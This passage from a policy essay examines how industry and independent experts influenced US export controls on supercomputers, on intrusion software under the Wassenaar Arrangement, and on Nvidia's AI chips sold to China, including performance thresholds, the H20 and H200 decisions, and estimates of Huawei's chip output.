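The second gap was that the study didn't assess whether countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, although the departments had asked for this. Its principal author told GAO that the government's data were too poor for such an assessment, and the study recommended collecting better data. The administration raised the limits without waiting for better data or doing its own threat analysis.

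The U.S. House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but this doesn't show how much the computers helped. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that nuclear simulations depend on data from real explosions, which few countries have. A country that has already tested weapons can use a fast computer to reduce the number of further tests and help conceal its progress, while a country without test data gains much less from the same machine. A limit in MTOPS can't account for this difference, and the tiers did so only crudely, since Tier 3 included countries with very different nuclear programmes.

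### The limits rise

Congress had already slowed the relaxation of controls. In late 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before shipping faster computers to Tier 3 countries, and it required officials to check on the machines after delivery. The executive branch also had to tell Congress about any change to the limits. Exporters had to give this advance notice until March 20, 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

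The limits rose quickly all the same. These were the main steps for Tier 3, by date of announcement.

| Announcement | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 revision | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The computer industry pressed for these increases. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that industry groups warned Congress that foreign competitors would make any sale US companies had to refuse. Some groups wanted the limit to keep rising, and others wanted the government to abandon MTOPS altogether. Officials justified the increases much as the industry did, by saying that comparable machines were widely available abroad.

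Many members of Congress complained that the official notices gave no clear assessment of how each increase would affect national security. GAO agreed, and testified in March 2001 that the justification for the January 2001 increase was inadequate. The administration announced a further increase within a year.

The industry was right that the limits needed to rise. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 civilian limit, exporters would have needed a licence to sell many ordinary office machines in China. It is less clear whether the industry was right about how far the limits should rise. The limit announced in 2002 was about 16 times the speed of the fastest of those desktops. Exporters could answer that buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster, which was true, but clusters suited some military tasks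 better than others. Someone needed to work out which tasks, and at what speeds, but the public justifications did not include that analysis.

### A new formula, and what it left out

Engineers were already looking for a better measure. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* includes a public discussion of alternatives to CTP on its agenda. The notice must predate 2002, when the bureau took its present name. The replacement took effect in the United States on April 24, 2006, after the Wassenaar members agreed on it the previous December.

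The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* page describes the new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), and a guide to calculating it, which the bureau prepared with the computing committee. APP counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 otherwise. The result is in weighted teraflops, or weighted trillions of operations per second. The new limit was 0.75, which a non-vector machine reached at a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops.

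The committee's members knew this subject well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* (2012) includes minutes from November 2012 in which Brandt explained to the committee why APP left out shorter numbers. In theory, a company could evade the control by building an extremely powerful 63-bit computer, which would have an APP of zero. Brandt thought nobody would, because existing software wouldn't run properly on it and it would never make money. Arithmetic on much shorter numbers was too imprecise for the military applications the control was meant to address.

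This reasoning was sound for nuclear simulation, but it didn't allow for AI. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and demand for them later made it very profitable to build chips that perform enormous numbers of low-precision calculations. APP doesn't count those calculations, so the AI chip controls of 2022 needed a different measure.

Nvidia had raised a related problem with the committee five years before Brandt's talk. According to February 2007 minutes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007), David Kirk of Nvidia told members that the company's graphics processors worked on 32-bit numbers and might move to 64-bit ones as early as 2008. Nobody had settled how APP should count the processors after that change, and Nvidia wanted to take part in the discussion. The committee thus learned of an important change in the technology about a year in advance, from the company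 responsible for it. By January 2020, the committee's agenda also included an industry presentation on AI chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting*.

At the same 2012 meeting, Brandt presented an industry proposal to delete the supercomputer control. The argument, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security minutes, was that nearly all supercomputers had become clusters of standard parts that the government no longer controlled. By then the rule applied to machines above 3 weighted teraflops only if a proprietary connection joined their processors, and such connections were becoming rare. In the words of the minutes, hardware performance was "obsolete" as a stand-in for military usefulness. The working group expected political resistance and suggested a higher limit as a fallback. The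 following year, the Wassenaar members kept the control and raised the limit to 8 weighted teraflops.

Supercomputer makers would have gained from deletion, and the proposal was also accurate about the market of 2012. But it wrongly assumed that high-performance computing had escaped control for good, when the floor in the Stanford method can fall as well as rise. Clusters were uncontrollable largely because governments had already lifted controls on the processors inside them. A decade later, the most useful processors for AI came from a handful of designers, and the US government again used hardware performance to decide what China could buy.

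### How industry's advice compares with independent analysis

The committee did its best public work on measurement. It helped produce a usable guide to the new formula and heard early about graphics processors. Its members understood the difference between a fast cluster and a fast single machine better than most officials could have. An outside team would probably have needed to ask the same companies for much of this information.

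Independent analysis was more helpful than industry in deciding where to set the limit. The Stanford study gave the government a reason for a particular number, one that took into account both military needs and the difficulty of enforcement. Industry's public arguments were mostly about how low the limit could go, and nobody could derive a limit from market evidence alone.

The study was still weak on foreign competitors, and GAO filled that gap partly by asking the Japanese manufacturers what they had sold. GAO could not fill the gap on military relevance, because that required the government to collect and analyse its own intelligence. Neither more independence nor more seats for industry would have solved this problem.

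Comparing the two kinds of advice is also somewhat unfair to the committee, which held its most sensitive discussions in closed session. Members may have given careful advice on military uses that the public has never seen. But GAO could identify the flaws in the Stanford study because the study published its reasoning, whereas outsiders cannot examine advice given in a closed meeting. H.R. 8284 would partly change this. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require each committee to send Congress a written assessment and recommendations at least once a year, although BIS would still not have to reply to them.

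## The 2013 control on intrusion software and the experts who helped rewrite it

The Commerce Department's technical advisory committees saw an early version of a control on hacking tools and raised no objection. The version that Wassenaar members adopted in 2013 would have hampered the people who find and repair security flaws. The United States needed most of 2016 and 2017 to get it changed, with help from two security industry experts. The episode is good evidence that a government needs specialists when it drafts a technical control, although the experts' employers also stood to gain from a narrower control.

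### What the members meant to stop

The Arab Spring uprisings revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the control to campaigners such as Privacy International, who pressed the British government to restrict exports of tools that intercept email, messages and webcam data. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar list. One covered "intrusion software", and the other, which later drew far fewer complaints, covered systems that monitor traffic across large internet networks.

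*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (Wolf, 2016) lists Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France as examples of the suppliers that members had in mind. Wolf, then the Commerce official in charge of export administration, described the control as the first attempt by any multilateral export control group to cover offensive cyber tools.

Under the definition, intrusion software avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats a computer's protective measures. It must also extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

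The members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, a term that in export law includes unpublished technical know-how. They chose not to control intrusion software itself because, Wolf explains, anyone with an infected computer could then have become an exporter without knowing it, for example by forwarding an infected email to another country.

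### How the wording caught a bug report

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in a program made by a German company. To prove the flaw is real, she writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. She privately sends the company the exploit and an explanation of how it works, so that engineers can fix the program before criminals find the flaw.

Her exploit gets past the program's protections and makes it run her instructions, so it meets the definition of intrusion software. Her good intentions make no difference, because the definition depends only on what code does. The 2013 text does not control the exploit itself, but it does control technology for developing intrusion software. Her explanation of how to build an exploit for this flaw is such technology, so she would need a licence to send it.

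She would not need a license to post the exploit and the explanation online, because export controls do not cover published information. Criminals would then see them as soon as the company did. At a House hearing in January 2016, Iain Mulholland, a security executive at the software company VMware, predicted that some researchers would publish this way, while others would give up or sell their findings on the black market (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017).

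A single report of a software flaw could require several licences. Mulholland (2016), in *Testimony for the Record*, described a flaw found by a researcher in Poland whose parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware managed its response from the United States and Canada, and its repair team was in India. By his count, the information would have needed licences to go from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of those countries to the United States, and from there to India. VMware would have needed several more to share it with foreign staff in its American offices.

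### The 2015 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally puts Wassenaar changes into US regulations without asking for comments first. This time its drafters began to worry that the technology entry was much broader than they had understood, so in May 2015 BIS published a proposal for comment, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. In it, BIS conceded that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS" and asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would hinder legitimate research.

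The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It expressly covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and many penetration-testing products, which attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. BIS would also have refused licences by default for any product that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. BIS itself was responsible for some of these restrictions. Hinck points out that it withdrew existing exemptions for commercially available software and offered none for security research.

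BIS received 264 comments, according to a figure given at the House hearing, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Commenters made three main objections:

- The definition was too broad. It would catch tools that recover an infected computer, for example, because they have to interact with the malware to regain control.
- Companies would need licences for routine defensive work, including tests of their own networks.
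- The technology entry could cripple research, because experts in different countries have to discuss exactly how an attacker could use a flaw before they can fix it.

Companies backed these objections with estimates. Symantec, a security software company, told the hearing that it would need at least 1,000 new licences, up from fewer than a dozen at the time. Microsoft received over 1,000 vulnerability reports a year and thought each might require three to five licences. Both companies had a reason to choose high figures, and neither estimate was based on experience with the rule. But needing even a fraction of those licences would have slowed work that often has to happen within hours.

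Commerce withdrew the proposal. According to Hinck, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote in March 2016 that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed at that year's Wassenaar meetings.

### Why the advisory committees missed it

Wolf told the hearing that Commerce had consulted industry on the 2013 control by showing the original idea to the relevant advisory committees, which understood it to affect only a very small number of products. Cheri McGuire of Symantec said the committees were mistaken because, as far as her company knew, no cybersecurity firm had a seat on them, and because the wording they saw was not the wording that Wassenaar members adopted. Wolf said there had been a committee covering cybersecurity at the time, but he promised to recruit more experts in the field.

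If McGuire was right, general industry representation was of little use here. A chip or computer engineer could easily read the definition and think of spyware, whereas someone who handled vulnerability reports every day would probably have thought of those reports. The committees also needed to see the final text, since its coverage depended on a few words. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation, told the hearing that industry's reaction had surprised her and that she would make the same decision again with the information she had in 2013.

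An open request for comments revealed the full extent of the problem. BIS had no legal duty to ask for comments, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public.

### Private experts on the delegation

All 41 members had to agree to any change to the text, and 31 had already put the control into force. A State Department official told the hearing that most had done so "without apparent controversy", so American negotiators had to explain why the United States alone found it unworkable.

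In June 2016 two private experts, Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, began attending the technical working group's meetings. Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had earlier created Microsoft's first programme of rewards for people who report flaws, according to Pindrop, a security company. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she wrote that the two helped to clarify the text and did not represent any US department.

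The first attempt failed in December 2016, when the other members would not agree to narrower language. The Americans tried again the next year with exemptions based on the exporter's purpose in sending the information. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris said that arms control officials dislike such exemptions because they consider them too easy to get around. She said that specific technical examples persuaded the other delegates, and that after that, 90 percent of the work was negotiating definitions. Countries disagreed, for instance, on whether "technology" includes source code.

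The members approved these changes in December 2017:

| Part of the control | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | Covers tools that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Replaces "operate" and "communicate with" by the narrower "command and control" |
| Know-how for developing intrusion software | No exemption for defensive work | Exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
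| Software updates | No exemption | Exempts products that only provide basic updates and upgrades |

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The researcher in the example can therefore send her explanation to the German company without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm this for a researcher who privately gives an exploit to a foreign vendor. The exemption would not apply if she sent the same explanation to a spyware company, because that company is not responsible for the repair and does not want the flaw fixed.

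The members kept the existing definition of intrusion software. Bill Wright of Symantec welcomed the changes but told CyberScoop that the definition was still far too broad and that the United States should keep pushing to narrow the control.

The United States did not put the control into force until early 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. *Information Security Controls* (2021), the implementing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added a general permission for exports to most destinations. The permission doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Most exports of the controlled tools to government users in many countries also need a licence, even if the purpose is to fix a flaw. BIS calculated that 120 of the 980 shipments in 2020 in the existing product categories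 affected by the rule would have needed a licence. That figure excludes the new categories, but it is far below what companies had predicted for the 2015 version.

### The case for stricter limits on surveillance exports

The campaigners who had asked for the control also disliked the 2015 proposal. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* warned that the proposed language lacked strong, clear protections for security research. Privacy International (2018) wanted licence requirements only for "strategically chosen, well-defined surveillance technologies", with explicit exceptions for research. The 2017 text partly met this demand for a precise control that still stops spyware.

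Campaigners and companies disagreed more about whether export controls should cover such software at all. Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft pointed out at the hearing that Italy had licensed Hacking Team's exports, and that leaked emails then showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. For Goodwin, this illustrated how hard it is to apply export controls to software. But someone who wants stricter limits could argue that Italy had the power to refuse those sales, so governments should be required to weigh human rights when they decide on a licence. The rewrite did not address this problem, because it settled which exports need a licence and left each government free to grant one.

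Supporters of stricter limits gained something from the rewrite. The United States wanted to delete the control in 2016 but adopted it once the text was narrower. BIS presented the result as a new restriction in *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021).

### How much the experts' interests mattered

Mulholland had testified for VMware in favour of renegotiation five months before he began advising the delegation. Over half of the vulnerability reports that VMware received from outsiders in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries, so changing the text would have saved the company a good deal of trouble. Moussouris ran a company in the same field. Neither was a neutral adviser, and even honest testimony from an interested expert needs checking. For example, Mulholland's spoken account of the Polish case at the hearing included a licence from the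 United States to Canada, which the BIS proposal did not require.

It is also unclear how much harm the 2013 text did in the countries that applied it. Symantec said it was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers studied the rules, and Moussouris said researchers had begun to censor themselves, but these are scattered reports from people who wanted the text changed. Mulholland attributed the lack of complaints elsewhere to other countries having much smaller security industries, an explanation that is plausible but also convenient for his argument.

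Officials could still check the experts' central claim by applying the published definition to an ordinary bug report, which required no secret intelligence or access to company records. The Department of Homeland Security, which had no commercial stake in the rule, told Congress that the government should re-examine it because the department's own response team shared information about flaws with more than 300 counterparts abroad. Privacy International, which wanted tighter limits on spyware, agreed with the companies that research needed protection. Krishna and Morgan's result on experts with opposed biases suggests that this agreement should count for more than another hundred comments from software firms.

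The experts' employers also stood to gain in a fairly harmless way. A company that can report a flaw without a licence saves time and legal fees, but it earns nothing from a repressive government. A company that asks to sell a controlled product, however, often wants revenue from the buyer that worries officials, and officials may need classified information to judge its claim that the sale is safe. The experts also had no vote, and the 2016 refusal showed that other governments were willing to turn them down.

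Penetration-testing software is a harder case because companies sell it and intruders can use the same products. The sellers' interest in looser rules is much closer to a chip maker's. The exemption for know-how does not cover these tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs, much of this software is specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software, and it remains subject to either the new control or the older encryption control.

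## Nvidia and the decisions on selling AI chips to China

The experts who helped rewrite the intrusion software control worked for companies that earned nothing from repressive governments. Nvidia, by contrast, wants to keep its market in China, which includes the buyers who worry officials. The Wire China reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, although sales there almost tripled. Nvidia influenced the decisions about its chips, on which it had no vote, by redesigning its products, by lobbying and, from 2025, through meetings between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump.

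### The thresholds of October 2022 and October 2023

In August 2022, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. A general rule followed on October 7. It covered any data-centre chip that met both of these conditions:

- The chip had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, with speed counted in trillions of operations per second and multiplied by bit length.
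- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The A100 only just met the thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its connection to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves chips idle until the data arrives.

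The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to avoid only one. It slowed the A100's connection to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with its connection cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Neither lost any speed on the arithmetic that AI models mostly use, so the H800 still scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Both chips were lawful to sell in China under the rule as BIS had written it.

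In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection speed from the test. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling many small chips instead of one large one.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
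| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Licence required, unless the exporter notifies BIS first and BIS raises no objection |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence required, unless the exporter notifies BIS first and BIS raises no objection |

The new rule covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to replace them. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its density of about 2.9 is also below the limit for chips in its TPP range.

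A chip company can design its products around a published threshold. It also knows better than officials which features customers value, and can give up the ones the rule measures while keeping the rest. An Nvidia engineer could have warned BIS in 2022 that the connection speed was easy to reduce, but had little reason to. An engineer from a rival company or a university might have been more willing to say so.

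Officials had argued for months over where to draw the 2023 line. According to The Wire China's sources, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the other three departments and the White House refused. Nvidia's lobbying seems to have had little effect at this stage. A former senior Commerce official said the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say over where the line went if it had taken a different approach.

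A person familiar with the discussions between officials and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment told The Wire China that the companies cooperated enough to convince many officials that narrow, targeted rules would work, and so kept a great deal of business in China. The person thought that may have been a mistake. If that account is right, the cooperative companies had more influence than combative ones, and gave officials more reason to be wary.

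### Two ways to measure the H20

A comparison of the H20 with the H100 gives opposite answers depending on the specification.

| Specification | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,368 | About 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's raw computing power. But its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory, is 19 percent higher, and for some work bandwidth matters more.

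A language model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes of memory. It generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each token. This takes about 21 milliseconds on an H100 and about 17.5 on an H20, so when serving a single user, an H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second and an H20 at most 57.

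Reading the user's question, however, depends mostly on arithmetic, because the chip can process all the tokens together and reads the weights only once. A 10,000-token document requires about 1,400 trillion operations. Using 8-bit numbers, the H100 could in theory finish in 0.7 seconds and the H20 in 4.7 seconds. Training a model also depends mostly on arithmetic.

These are theoretical maximums that real systems don't reach, and the H20's advantage shrinks when a chip generates answers for many users at once, because it then reads the model's weights once for all of them. Still, an engineer could fairly call the H20 badly weakened if officials are worried about China training new models, or slightly improved if they are worried about China running models it already has. Running models has become a bigger use of chips as models have begun to write out long chains of reasoning before they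 answer. The 2023 thresholds did not account for memory bandwidth.

### The H20 ban, the reversal and the revenue deal

In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock. The company told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials were thus now restricting chips by measures on which the H20 was strong. They made this change in a notice to one company and did not publicly explain how they had weighed the measures.

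The ban lasted about three months. In July, Huang announced that he had met Trump and other officials and that the government had assured Nvidia it would grant the licences. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* sets out both sides' arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals. He also said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack".

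Twenty national security experts, including former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and would help modernise the Chinese military. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the chips "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities". Nvidia could not have established this from its own knowledge, because the chips' military value depends on what the Chinese military already has and plans to do. The letter's signatories had more experience with such questions, but most of them were also outside government by then.

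John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked officials to compare the H20 with what Chinese companies could make rather than with better American chips. Lutnick had compared it with Nvidia's other chips when he dismissed it as the company's "fourth-best", but that ranking does not measure what the H20 would add in China.

In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the China sales in exchange for licences. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the deal suggested decisions were no longer based on "careful calculations about the effect on Chinese military power". Analysts who spoke to Gordon saw the deal as a one-off, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested extending the arrangement to other products.

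The deal gave the government its own conflict of interest, because it would now earn money by approving a sale. There were also fewer officials who might have resisted. The Wire China reports that cuts to the National Security Council had removed much of the administration's technical expertise, and quotes a former official who compared the situation to trying "to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists."

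### The H200 and the laboratory test

On December 3, 2025, Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* quotes one senator as saying that anyone who wanted "objective advice" on selling to China should not ask Huang. Five days later, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory. TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* puts the government's fee on the sales at 25 percent. The timing doesn't show that the meetings changed the decision, and no public record shows whether they did.

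The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20 (The Express Tribune, 2026), so this was a much larger concession than the one in July. BIS's January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Officials appear to have set the limits to fit these two existing products.

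The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for exports from other countries, so sellers who want the easier review must first send the chips through the United States.

The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives BIS its name. BIS doesn't approve laboratories in advance, but it can disqualify one at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then has to find another. The rule doesn't specify who pays the laboratory. It bars the laboratory from any financial stake in the parties and from any benefit "other than by the fees they are paid". The exporter will presumably pay those fees, so a laboratory that wants to be hired again has some reason to be accommodating.

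The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and carry out the tests there. It picks a representative sample from each batch and confirms that four specifications are no higher than the exporter stated: TPP, total memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and the capacity of the memory packaged with it. These are all physical properties that a competent laboratory can measure with little dispute. The rule lists no security test, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said when announcing it that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security".

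Laboratory tests can't show who will use a chip, so the applicant certifies that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. The applicant also submits a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries, and the buyer's description of how it screens its customers. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, objected that the system would rely on Chinese buyers to be truthful about their customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

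The government therefore required independent evidence on the point where a chip company would find it hardest to mislead anyone. The rule also caps the total computing power of a product exported to China at half of what the seller has shipped to US customers, but the seller supplies both figures.

### How strong is Huawei?

Trump reportedly based his decision to allow the H200 on foreign availability. He saw a lower security risk because the Chinese company Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Huang had good reason to want that finding, and outsiders can check it more fully than any other part of the dispute.

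White House officials had examined Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. They concluded that it performed on par with Nvidia's NVL72, which uses 72 of Nvidia's best chips, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* also describes the systems as rivals in performance, but notes that Huawei's uses significantly more energy to run five times as many chips.

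*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, defends comparing whole systems. It argues that Huawei's chip is plainly worse, but that Huawei competes by linking many chips together, so single chips are the wrong thing to compare. This is a fair argument about what one customer can do with one system, but the number of systems China can have depends on how many chips Huawei can make. With 200,000 chips, for example, Huawei could build about 520 CloudMatrix systems.

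In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing that Huawei's production capacity for advanced AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned that China was catching up quickly. Other estimates have differed widely.

| Date and source of estimate | What it counts | Number of chips |
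|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, Wall Street Journal | Planned deliveries of the 910B and 910C in 2025 | Over 800,000 |
| June 2025, Commerce Department | Production capacity in 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| December 2025, US officials, as reported | Possible 910C production in 2026 | "A few million" |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | All Huawei AI chip production in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| October 2026, IDC | Shipments in China, January to June 2025 | Over 300,000 |
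| October 2026, IDC | Shipments in China, January to June 2026 | 572,000 |

The Journal's figure comes from TrendForce, and the officials' conclusion from Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. IDC is a market research firm, whose numbers AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) relays from Reuters. Epoch AI, a research group that sells no chips, published its estimate in Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

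The Commerce Department's ceiling looks too low. If IDC is right, Huawei shipped more chips in the first half of 2025 than Kessler thought it could make all year. Both figures could be correct, because shipments can include chips made earlier. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, may have unwittingly made chips for Huawei before US officials tightened the rules. But an old chip is as useful to a Chinese customer as a new one, so the Commerce figure was a misleading guide to foreign availability.

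The "few million" for 2026 looks too high. It would mean at least two million of one type of chip, while Somala and Bye expect 1.5 million of all types, and IDC's count for the first half of the year suggests an even lower total. The administration's estimate of Huawei's output had grown at least tenfold between June and December. Kessler gave the low figure in answer to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The high figure came out as the White House explained why it would sell the H200. Each figure suited the administration's policy at the time, so official estimates call for almost as much caution as a seller's.

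In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, from May 2026, Huang said that China already had all the chips it needed, so it didn't need Nvidia's. He added that Huawei had had a record year and was "flourishing in our absence".

The claim about Huawei's growth has held up well, but the claim about need has not. IDC's figures show Huawei's shipments rising 86 percent in a year. IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent but still more than Huawei's total. Somala and Bye calculate that Huawei's best chip of 2026 has half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Because Huawei will also make only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia this year, it will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger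 data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that a major Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

Huang also made a narrower claim, that China has "more than ample" technology for its national security needs. Market data can't confirm or refute this, because a military might need only a small fraction of the chips that a leading AI company does. Only intelligence agencies could say how small that fraction is, so Nvidia can't check the claim either.

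So Huang was right about the direction Huawei was moving, at a time when the government's public figure was too low, but wrong about how far it had got. This roughly fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a biased expert's advice can be informative in outline but not in detail. Ignoring Nvidia would have deprived officials of some useful information, but treating its account of a competitor as an accurate measurement would have been a worse mistake.

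### The same question in Beijing

Chinese officials have also had to judge how Nvidia's chips compare with domestic ones. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had summoned Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which all design chips, to report how their products compared with those Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. According to the newspaper's sources, the regulators concluded that the domestic chips were as good or better. The internet regulator then told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

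The companies that supplied the comparison stood to gain the sales that Nvidia would lose. Alibaba and Baidu had mixed interests, because they also buy chips in large numbers and would suffer from bad ones. The finding was probably correct on raw computation, at least for Huawei. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the 910C at 60 percent of an H100, which would make it about four times as powerful as an H20. But raw computation was where the H20 was weakest, because Nvidia had limited it to comply with US law.

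In December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited news reports that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Such a refusal doesn't show that the Chinese chips are as good, because a government may turn away a better foreign product to build up its own industry.

Huawei has made large claims too. Its chairman Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 don't support this, though Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since. Nvidia and Huawei are rivals, yet each gains when its own government believes that Huawei is strong. Krishna and Morgan found that a second expert with the same bias adds nothing, so an official who heard this from both companies would have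 learned less than their rivalry suggests.

### Smuggling, Huang's resignation and the November rule

Nvidia also gave officials its view on whether its chips were reaching China illegally. Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, published a report on smuggling in March 2025, Nvidia asked for a meeting within an hour. Hammond told The Wire China that the company's representatives made the same claim at the meeting, and that a person would have to be "totally uninformed" to believe it.

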